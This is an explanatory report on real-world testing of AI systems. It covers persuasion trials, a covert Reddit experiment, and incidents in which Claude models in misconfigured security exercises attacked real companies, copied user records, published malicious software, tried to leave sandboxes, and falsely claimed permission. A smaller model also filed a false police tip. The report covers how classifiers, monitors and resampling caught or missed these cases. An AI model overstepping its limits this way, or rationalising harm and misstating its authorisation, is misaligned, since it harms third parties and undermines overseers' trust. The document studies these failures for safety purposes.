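Much larger trials have tested AI persuasion on people who agreed to take part. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Across conditions, the conversations moved people an average of 9.4 points towards the AI's side. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they initially opposed the AI's side. After a month, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

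Models were most persuasive when they filled a conversation with factual claims, but they were also less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Personalization increased persuasion by only 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of profiling far more precisely than the Zurich team did, and without secretly profiling anyone.

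*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes four experiments on real elections. In one, more than 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in the 2024 presidential election. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that people who favoured the other candidate shifted by up to almost four points out of 100. According to Scientific American, effects were larger among about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles, and largest among 500 people discussing a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. Roughly a third of the effect lasted more than a month.

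These trials have the randomized control groups that the Zurich experiment lacked, but they are less realistic. Lin and colleagues' participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out. In both studies, people talked about politics because researchers had asked them to. Hackenburg and colleagues call this a "critical bottleneck", because nobody knows how many people would choose to have such a conversation.

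### A field trial with partial disclosure

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) comes closest to combining realism with consent. The researchers built a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, had American voters use it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For eight weeks, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's existing view on universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) in one group, but only when a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an ordinary version, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive chat about basic income as part of the final survey.

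Participants had agreed beforehand that they might encounter persuasive information, but the researchers kept the chatbot's instructions secret.

Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (95% interval 0.00 to 0.07), while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, this corresponds to a shift in support of about 1 percentage point for the covert argument and 21 for the open conversation. There is only borderline evidence that covert persuasion had any effect, but strong evidence that its average effect was small.

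The main reason was that the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never encountered it, even though the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. Among people who received at least one persuasive message because of their assignment, the estimated effect was 0.068. The messages were also brief, with a median of 54 words in the sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

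The tenfold difference between the two methods is partly due to timing. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas many people in the covert group had last read an argument days or weeks earlier. If the open conversation's effect faded as fast as GPT-4o's did in Hackenburg and colleagues' trial, it would be about 0.14 after a month. That is four times the covert effect, but only about twice the effect on people whom the covert messages reached. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks later, which would have tested this, but cancelled it because the first result was small.

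The trial by Velez and colleagues doesn't refute the Zurich draft. People who post on r/changemyview have asked for an argument, so there is already an opportunity to persuade them, and an account posing as a fellow member may earn a kind of trust that a chatbot doesn't. But most people rarely ask strangers to change their minds, so the trial is much better evidence than the draft about whether a company could influence its users through ordinary chats.

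### The argument for covert testing

The researchers told the moderators that disclosing the AI "would have rendered the study unfeasible", and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. Their case for a covert test depends on three claims:

- AI persuasion is a real threat, and society needs to know how large it is.
- People who know about a test behave differently, so an open test gives the wrong answer.
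- The test adds little to the risks that people already face online.

If all three are true, a covert test may prevent more harm than it causes.

The threat is real. The consented trials show that AI can shift political opinions, and Velez and colleagues note that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball. There was little field evidence at the time of the Zurich experiment, so the moderators were too harsh when they said it showed nothing new because other researchers had already studied personalized and AI-written arguments. But the experiment had no randomized human comparison and no measure of lasting opinion, so a regulator could not have used it to learn how much more dangerous AI accounts are than human ones. Since a study of an important subject is not always valuable, an ethics committee should weigh the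 risks against what the particular design can reveal.

The claim that disclosure changes the result is partly true. Labelling every comment "an AI wrote this" would have turned the experiment into a test of labelled AI. But researchers can tell people that they are in a study and that some replies may come from an AI, without saying which ones. They can also tell a forum's moderators without telling its members. The Zurich team did neither. The moderators say they would have refused, but expecting a refusal is a poor reason not to ask.

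The claim about risk is the weakest of the three. In its favour, the posters had asked for counterarguments, and a researcher had read every comment. But the team still let through the invented rape survivor, which suggests that they were checking for harmful advice and overlooked the harm of deception. A real survivor might have confided in that account. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't.

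The researchers should have counted the loss of trust as a harm, even if members lost trust only because they found out about the experiment. The researchers had always planned to disclose it, so they could have foreseen this harm. It also affected people who had never received an AI reply, and individual consent forms would not have covered their interests.

Another defence, from a reader's comment below the Retraction Watch article, is that the experiment would have added little harm if bots had already overrun r/changemyview. But that would also undermine the research, because the more bots there were, the less the Zurich team could know about whom they had persuaded.

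Outside review did not correct the team's judgement. In April 2024, the team asked a university ethics committee to approve four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. The committee called the forum study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not legally binding. The moderators say the team later switched from arguments based on values to personalized ones without consulting the committee again. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and said that in future the committee would coordinate with online communities before such experiments.

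On balance the experiment was not justified, because it imposed a risk on other people to get an answer that its design made unreliable. This doesn't rule out field experiments in general. *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, by Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, calls the Zurich study unethical but defends experiments that communities can know about. If the scandal discouraged all such work, companies would be almost the only ones able to study how their products influence people.

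### Alternatives to deceiving people without consent

Researchers can get people's consent in advance to a later deception, but doing so reduces the study's external validity. When Velez and colleagues did this, they invited 4.97 million registered voters, and only 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in 1,000. Those who joined were more politically engaged than voters in general, and the warning may have made them more suspicious. However, the researchers randomly assigned which participants received the covert messages, so the choice to enrol did not bias the comparison between groups.

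Another option is to hide only whether the persuader is human or AI. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people agreed to have conversations without being told which kind of partner they had. Partners were randomly assigned, which provides the human comparison missing from the Zurich experiment.

Debriefing, or telling participants the truth afterwards, can repair some of the damage. Participants in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) learned at the end whether a person or an AI had tried to persuade them, and saw the correct answer when a question had one. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the consent form warned that information might be inaccurate, and people who had heard arguments for a conspiracy theory had to complete a corrective session before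 leaving. Debriefing works well in a survey because researchers know who took part. On a public forum, they can contact the original poster but not the strangers who read the comment.

OpenAI has tested its models on a downloaded copy of r/changemyview. This deceives nobody, but the original poster never sees the AI's reply, so the test cannot show whether it would have changed that person's mind.

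A forum could also ask its members to opt in to receiving some undisclosed AI replies over the following year. If experienced human volunteers earned a delta on 10% of posts and AI on 17%, researchers would need about 370 posts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Zurich team found 1,061 suitable posts in four months, so if a fifth of posters opted in, the study would take about 14 months. This would be slower than the covert experiment, but it would produce a randomized comparison, and the team could survey the posters afterwards. The study would still need the moderators' agreement.

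### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires consent for the real-world tests it regulates. Article 60 sets the approval procedure and time limits for tests of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, marking exams and deciding who gets credit. Under Article 61, the company must obtain each participant's informed consent before the test begins. It must explain the test's purpose, conditions, duration and any inconvenience it may cause. It must also tell people that they may refuse or leave at any time without giving a reason, and how to have the system's decisions about them reversed or disregarded. People who leave can demand that the company delete their personal data.

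The Act has one exception to its consent requirement that resembles the Zurich researchers' defence. In law enforcement, testers may go ahead without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. The test must then have no negative effect on the people involved, and the testers must delete those people's personal data afterwards. Companies and academics do not have the same exception.

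Article 57 deals with regulatory sandboxes, in which a national authority supervises the development and testing of an AI system before it goes on the market. A sandbox can include tests in real-world conditions. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids fines under the Act, but it remains liable for damage to other people.

Articles 60 and 61 have applied since 2 August 2026. Amendments in 2026 gave member states until 2 August 2027 to set up their sandboxes, and postponed the main requirements for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The testing rules therefore took effect before the requirements the tests are meant to check. Until December 2027, a company has less reason to do a supervised test, because it can sell the system without meeting those requirements.

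These articles would probably not have prevented the Zurich experiment even if they had been in force. The Act exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and its list of high-risk uses does not cover debating teachers' pay with strangers. The list does include chatbots designed to influence how people vote, so a company testing one would need consent. The consent rules protect only participants, not other readers of a discussion or, when the system is an agent, the shops and websites it deals with.

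### Company tests under terms of service

The consent rules also leave out most of the experiments that technology companies run. Wide use alone does not make a general-purpose chatbot a high-risk system, so Article 61 would not require consent for an A/B test like the one OpenAI ran on GPT-4o in April 2025. Companies rely instead on terms of service, which users accept when they sign up. In 2014, after Facebook had altered the feeds of more than 689,000 users to study their emotions, its defenders similarly cited the company's data use policy, according to Pursuit.

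Accepting such terms is a much weaker form of consent than Article 61 requires. A user agrees once, in general language, to changes that the company has not yet thought of, and usually cannot refuse a particular test without giving up the product. Data protection law still applies, and the AI Act bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, but neither gives users a general right to know that they are in an experiment.

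ChatGPT's users at least knew they were talking to an AI and had chosen to use it. The people on r/changemyview had made no such choice, which is a good reason to judge the Zurich team more harshly. But a company's test can reach far more people, and no outside ethics committee has to review it first. For most changes, such as a faster model or a new layout, asking every user for consent would be a nuisance and protect nobody. For a change that could plausibly alter users' political beliefs or emotional state, companies could do as Velez and colleagues did and ask for volunteers, tell them what kind of influence to expect, and keep only the details secret.

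## AI agents tested on real shops, websites and computer systems

An agent that can spend money, fill in forms or log in to computers can harm people who have never used it. Tests on real systems give realistic evidence about that danger, but they also put people at risk who haven't agreed to take part.

### Project Vend

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payments. The model chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack, and Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop at its request.

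The model lost money, and the shop's value fell from about $1,000 to under $800. According to Anthropic's June 2025 account, the model passed up $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and gave a staff discount although nearly all its customers were staff. For about a day, it also wrote as though it were a person and promised to deliver orders wearing a blazer.

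For a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the two companies switched to newer models and gave them better tools, including a record of what each item had cost. They required the shopkeeper to check prices and delivery times before giving a quote, added a second agent as its manager, and opened shops in New York and London. Loss-making weeks became rare, but the agents still showed poor judgement. The agents were willing to agree to an onion contract that a 1958 US law forbids, and they offered someone a job as a guard for less than the minimum wage. When the *Wall Street Journal* tried a version in its newsroom, reporters talked it into giving away most of its stock, and it lost more than $1,000.

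Like red teaming, a single run such as the first month provides very little evidence about how often failures happen. Suppose that each month-long run fails with probability *p*. Even if *p* is only 5%, the first run will fail one time in 20, so one bad month is consistent with any failure rate from about 5% to 100%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The many decisions within the month do not help much, because they came from one model with one set of notes, dealing with the same customers.

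The improvement in the second phase is also hard to explain, because the model, the tools, the rules and the management all changed. Anthropic thought that the required checks had helped a lot and the manager much less, but it did not measure either effect. With several shops open, the investigators could have switched the manager on and off in randomly chosen weeks and compared the profits. The customers were also unusual, since many were AI company employees who enjoyed tricking the shopkeeper, so the trial was partly red teaming.

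The design kept the harm small because the stock was cheap, the investigators bore the losses, and the customers knew they were dealing with an AI.

### Four incidents in security tests

In 2026, Claude models harmed outsiders during tests that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Irregular, a company that builds security tests for Anthropic, had supplied the networks. The models had been told that they had no internet access, and their instructions set no limits on where to look for the flag. They also ran without the classifiers that block hacking in Anthropic's public products.

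Anthropic started looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a set of runs that the search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January, which it disclosed on 9 September.

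| Model | Harm to outsiders | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered a third party's system, changed its settings and read one person's private information | Used up its text allowance |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, copied user records and deleted an account | Lost access |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Session timed out |
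| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system and copied files | Recognised a real company and stopped |

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan picked out. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

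Finding all four again is only mildly reassuring, partly because Anthropic already knew what they looked like. If a search catches each incident with probability *d*, it catches all four with probability *d*⁴, which is 5% when *d* is about 0.47. The result is therefore compatible with a search that misses half of all such incidents.

Neither total gives a useful failure rate. Six of the 141,006 runs in the first search caused harm, or about one in 23,500, but a model on a sealed network cannot do this kind of harm. A better measure, which could be far higher, would be the share of runs that cause harm when a model is connected by mistake and cannot complete its task.

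The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions, so a developer that waited for complaints would have concluded that its tests were harmless.

Anthropic audits each model's alignment before release, partly by having another AI system put it in situations that might lead it to misbehave. Anthropic acknowledges that these audits did not lead it to expect misalignment this severe. They had never included a security exercise with mixed signals about whether the environment was real and no solution within the exercise's intended limits. Anthropic has since added one but expects that other gaps remain.

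### What the models believed

In July, Anthropic said the models had mistaken real companies for parts of the exercise because they had read that there was no internet access. It called this mistake arguably reasonable. This explanation relied heavily on the models' chain of thought. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

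The revised explanation is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had seen milder examples before. In a business test, for instance, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to join in price-fixing, which it had earlier called unethical.

To test for bias, the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled new evidence as real in only 1% of its actions, described it as simulated in 72%, and not addressed the question in the other 27%. For the internal research model, the researchers looked at the period when it was actively investigating whether the internet was real. Copies judged 66% of the evidence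 to be real, compared with 31% in the original run.

These comparisons are not quite fair to the models, because the copies saw each piece of evidence without the earlier context, including the false statement that there was no internet access. Someone who trusts such a statement should need more evidence to change their mind. Suppose a model starts at odds of 99 to 1 that it is in a simulation, and each new piece of evidence is twice as likely to appear on the real internet. If the pieces are independent, seven of them multiply the odds of the real internet by 128, which makes it more likely than a simulation. Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions, so the false statement alone does not excuse it.

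Security exercises often include realistic details on purpose, which is the best defence of the model. If the imitation were perfect, each piece of evidence would be equally likely in an exercise and on real systems, so it shouldn't change the model's estimate of which one it was in. But an exercise that imitates the entire internet is implausible, and Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether it was in one.

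Other evidence of insincerity is weaker. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when the researchers described the question as private, compared with 13% otherwise. In 44 of the 234 actions in which the model explicitly referred to a simulation, tools that translate its internal activity into words indicated that the environment was real while the model was writing that it was simulated. These tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic treats their results as inconclusive.

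Opus 4.7 does not fit the July explanation, because it recognised that the company it was attacking was real. When asked at various points in the run, it said 89% of the time that the company was real, but 75% of the time it also said it had permission. When the researchers asked who had given permission, it always admitted that nobody had. The early version of Opus 4.6 likewise treated its targets as part of the exercise without ever describing them as simulated.

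### Re-running the models with altered evidence

The researchers tested these explanations by resampling. They cut a transcript at a chosen point, edited what the model had just seen, and let the model continue from there many times. An AI grader recorded whether the model still took the harmful action. Everything before the edit stays the same, so a consistent difference between the edited and unedited versions shows the effect of the edit. This is much better evidence of what caused the action than the model's own explanation.

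The re-runs of Mythos 5 began just before it committed to publishing the malicious software. The model said its target might be real in about 11% of re-runs, rising to 88% when there were stronger signs that the environment was real. Yet it went on acting outside its test environment in about 45% of re-runs in both cases. If it had been acting this way because it believed nothing was real, weakening that belief should have made it more cautious.

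This is the most worrying result in the investigation, but a model that admits its target "may" be real could still think that very unlikely. When the researchers inserted text that stated clearly that the system was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, although in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Prohibitions made Opus 4.7 much less likely to act against the real company, while added proof that the company existed made almost no difference. The model took some action in about 69% of unedited re-runs and 67% of those with the added proof. A notice forbidding access reduced this to 23%, with most of the action limited to reading information, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

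A single run can be misleading. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its most recent model, an internal research model, had stopped once it recognised a real company. When the researchers re-ran the model from that moment and let it take up to ten more actions, it stopped only 5.5% of the time. If each further set of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions (1 − 0.945¹⁰). If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

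Some of the edits suggest simple remedies. When the researchers told the internal model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it always ended the task within four turns of discovering that its target had gone offline. A reminder of the permitted targets stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of re-runs when it came immediately before the model's next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

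Resampling explains particular moments but does not measure how often they arise. The model's context also includes everything it did before the point where resampling starts, so the model may continue a harmful course of action partly because it has already begun one.

### The simulated replica

To see how models would behave from the start, Anthropic built a simulated exercise with the same trap, which models could solve only by going outside the permitted limits. An AI auditor simulated the surrounding internet. The researchers counted a run as severely harmful if the model did something like break into a third party's system, plant malicious software or deceive a person. A separate set of ordinary programming tasks tested whether models would try to leave their sandbox, the closed environment they worked in.

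| Model | Severe harm in the security exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic ran the security exercise 150 times, so chance cannot explain the gap between Mythos 5 and the two newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newest models look better only in comparison with Mythos 5. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did slightly better than either of them, and versions of both caused real incidents. The sandbox tests show clearer progress.

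These percentages don't predict how often models will misbehave in real use. The auditor tried to provoke misbehaviour, which probably raised the percentages, and nobody knows how often real users give a model an impossible task with unclear limits. A deeper problem is that any model that concluded the replica was a simulation was right.

Let *b* be the chance that a model mistakes the real internet for a simulation. Let *h*₁ be its chance of doing severe harm when it makes that mistake, and *h*₀ its chance when it doesn't. Then its chance of doing severe harm on the real internet is

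*b* × *h*₁ + (1 − *b*) × *h*₀

The replica provides some evidence about *h*₁ and *h*₀. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only when they had written that their surroundings were simulated, which suggests that *h*₀ is close to zero for them. It was not close to zero for Opus 4.7, which knowingly attacked a real company. But the replica cannot be used to measure *b*, because a model can mistake reality for a simulation only when its surroundings are real.

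Suppose that two models each do harm in half the runs in which they think nothing is real, and never otherwise. If one mistakes the real internet for a simulation 60% of the time and the other does so 2% of the time, they will do harm in 30% and 1% of real runs respectively. Both could still behave identically in the replica. The nearest evidence about *b* comes from resampling the internal research model's investigation of its surroundings. The model wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time, but this result covers only one model, which had read that it had no internet access.

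In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, however, a model misbehaved less when it said it was in a test, as in the experiments on covert rule-breaking. Hacking exercises differ, probably because the model is asked to attack, and believing that it is only in an exercise makes the attack seem acceptable.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute also gave Mythos 5 a similar security challenge and deliberately connected it to the internet, as was its standard practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35%), the model went beyond the intended limits in ways that affected real people and organisations. This rate is well below the replica's 82%. The comparison is rough because the tasks and definitions of harm differed, but it is a reason not to read the replica's percentages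 as real-world rates. The test also shows that Mythos 5 can do this kind of harm even when the internet connection is deliberate.

### Operational failure or alignment failure

Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. There is a good case for this view, since none of the four incidents would have happened if somebody had checked that the networks were sealed. The models had instructions to attack something and false information about their surroundings, and nobody had told them what was off limits. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task after accidentally making its target unreachable, but the command for giving up did not work, and seven more attempts also failed. Anthropic also found no sign that the models were pursuing goals of their own, working together or hiding what they had done.

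By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) no longer described the incidents as only operational issues. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* was more critical of the models, arguing that the system had followed its instructions "on a false premise it defended against contrary evidence".

The resampling experiments, which change one factor at a time, support both views. The misconfiguration gave the models the opportunity to cause harm, and their tendencies affected what they did with it. Improving a model's instructions often stopped the harm, but the harm also varied a great deal when researchers put different models in the same situation. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it held back from the next step about 23% of the time, while Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 held back every time. In the internal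 research model's transcript, however, Opus 5 almost never held back.

The models' part in the failure matters more for a decision about release. A company can seal its own test networks, but its customers will make their own mistakes, and a model that ignores signs of danger will keep that tendency after release. Anthropic considers such severe behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking for a cyberattack and other safeguards are running. It tested those safeguards on the three incidents it had analysed in depth. The security classifiers on Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and a classifier in Anthropic's coding product would have blocked two. One of the systems that reviews transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. These checks are useful, but developers usually find it easier to catch incidents they have already studied than new ones.

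An earlier choice between two versions of Mythos 5 may be part of the cause. One version had trained on tasks meant to teach it to respect limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded it for giving up. The other had trained without these tasks and had also been penalised for asking unnecessary questions. This second version did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake. As with OpenAI's GPT-4o update, people's clear preference for a model outweighed weak signs of a problem. In a later experiment, Anthropic added a wider range of such tasks midway through training. The resulting model had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning, compared with 4 for the released model, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better.

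Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic's own analysis. The company published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check its interpretation of the most serious incident. In September it also announced an agreement for METR to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to staff who are allowed to share confidential information.

In October, METR published a separate, much more limited assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It drew only on Anthropic's August risk report and is not an independent finding about the four incidents. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but METR says that Anthropic removed nothing and that the conclusions did not change.

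### Unintended actions on live websites

Milder problems also occurred in tests unrelated to hacking. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes models running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, getting around restrictions on data, and evading the limits of their own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic said the real-world impact was minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents. It attributed most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that a model works around an obstacle instead of stopping.

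According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, had the job on 18 July of inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form there to suggest that it might have information about a killing. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached investigators.

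CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. That was 81 days after the tip. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times. The harm was small only because a spam filter caught the tip. If it had reached a detective or a victim's family, they would have treated it as real for weeks because of the delay.

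Nobody asked Haiku 4.5 to deceive the police, so this case weakens the argument that models overstep only when told to attack. But the researchers had told it to act on random pages and had not first excluded those where a false entry could hurt someone, so the test's design was at least as much to blame as the model.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic did not report the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. Without these figures, outsiders cannot estimate how often such incidents happen or compare models. Anthropic was still reviewing a much larger set of transcripts when it published.

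The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring software reliably caught such behaviour. The software blocked every case in the report. A stronger test would use cases the developers had not seen.

### Realism and containment

The UK's AI Security Institute has also stopped giving models internet access as standard in its security tests. Anthropic now asks outside testers who use unreleased models with reduced security safeguards to isolate their networks by default and check the isolation before every evaluation. It also asks them to check that each task has a solution, state which targets are allowed, and monitor runs as they happen. It wants prompts to tell a model not to use the internet instead of claiming that it has no access, because that may be false.

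These rules are sensible, but they remove some of the conditions that exposed the problem. The four incidents happened because tasks broke, limits were unclear and the models' information was wrong. Real workplaces have all these faults. A model that behaves well in a sealed exercise with clear rules and a working target may still behave badly when a customer's server goes down. Developers therefore need to test broken and ambiguous tasks too. They can do this safely in a sealed network, but the results will have the same weakness as Anthropic's replica. OpenAI makes a similar compromise when it simulates the tools of its coding agents.

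Some tests can keep part of the realism without putting strangers at risk. Project Vend used real money and real customers, but limited the possible losses and who would bear them. Website owners could agree to let agents work on copies of their sites, with staff answering messages as they normally would. On other people's live sites, investigators could let agents read pages but require a person to approve each submission. This would have stopped the Philadelphia tip. It would also make the test less realistic, because many customers supervise agents less closely, but investigators could still record what the agent had tried to do.

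The case for the remaining tests on live systems depends on what a developer could learn only from them. One such thing is *b*, the chance that a model mistakes the real internet for a simulation. The model only has to read pages to show whether it recognises real systems. Testing whether it would then attack them puts strangers at risk, and resampling can partly answer that question.

Developers cannot get outsiders' consent before an accident, but they can notify them quickly afterwards. The Next Web reports that OpenAI has asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls. This requirement would help only if developers also searched their records promptly. Anthropic notified the first three organisations within a week of starting its search, but the January intrusion went unnoticed until August.

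## What the experiments can establish, compared

The seven cases differ in whom they exposed, what they measured and how strong a claim their results can support.

| Case | Who or what was exposed | Comparison | Outcome measured | Main threat to the inference | Strongest claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release of GPT-2 | The public, in four steps | None | Misuse that OpenAI noticed | Monitors could miss skilled abusers | Little sign of misuse by amateurs on the forums OpenAI watched |
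| Biology trial | 153 novices | Internet alone, at random | Completing the core laboratory tasks | Too few successes | Few novices finished, even with mid-2025 models |
| Replay of ChatGPT conversations | An unreleased model, but no users | Failure rates after release | Replies flagged by graders | The same graders score forecast and outcome | Forecasts of fairly common failures had a typical error of about 1.5-fold |
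| A/B test of GPT-4o | A small share of ChatGPT users | The previous version, at random | Ratings and return visits | Approval is not safety | Users liked the update |
| Trials of chatbot users | Hundreds to about 2,000 adults per trial | Another kind of chatbot, or a shorter break from AI, at random | Self-reported loneliness and dependence | Small effects and self-reports | Average effects over two to four weeks are small |
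| Reddit experiment | Forum members who had not consented | Other AI replies, at random; human replies, not at random | Public "deltas" | No randomized human comparison | Profiling people gave no detectable advantage |
| Agents on real systems | Outside companies and websites | None for the incidents; altered re-runs afterwards | Harmful actions | Unknown number of comparable situations | Some models will harm outsiders, and changing what they read changes how often |

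Only the trials of chatbot users combined random assignment with a direct measure of harm, and the harm they measured was a slight change in loneliness. GPT-2's release and the agent incidents involved more serious dangers but had no control group.

More participants would have made the biology and loneliness trials more precise, but would not have fixed the main flaws in the A/B test or the Reddit experiment.

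### Tests with and without people

Developers can test a model without recruiting anyone, by questioning it directly or replaying old conversations through it. These tests can show what the model will write, but a trial of medical advice suggests that they are poor predictors of how people will use its answers.

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read scenarios written by doctors, such as one about a young man with a severe headache after a night out. They had to name the likely conditions and decide what to do, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine.

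Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports that models given medical scenarios directly identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group. The researchers concluded that neither benchmarks nor conversations with simulated patients had predicted these difficulties.

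The models had most of the medical knowledge they needed, which means much of the loss in performance happened in conversation. Participants often left out important details, and the models often mixed good advice with bad. The researchers examined only 30 conversations by hand, too few to measure precisely how much each problem contributed. A user's chance of success is roughly the chance that the model names the right condition times the chance that the user then accepts it. A success rate near 34% could mean that the model names the right condition 95% of the time and users accept it 36% of the time, or the reverse. In the first case the developer should make the answers clearer, and in the second it should train the model to ask better questions.

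*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that standard tests skip the work of turning a patient's complaint into a usable description, which doctors do by taking a history. It cites a 1975 study in which doctors' diagnoses after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final diagnoses for 66 of 80 new patients. It also cites an evaluation of ChatGPT Health, a newer product, in which the chatbot underrated the urgency of more than half of the emergencies. In borderline cases, its advice also shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when family or friends played down the symptoms. A test that supplies only the medical facts would miss this shift.

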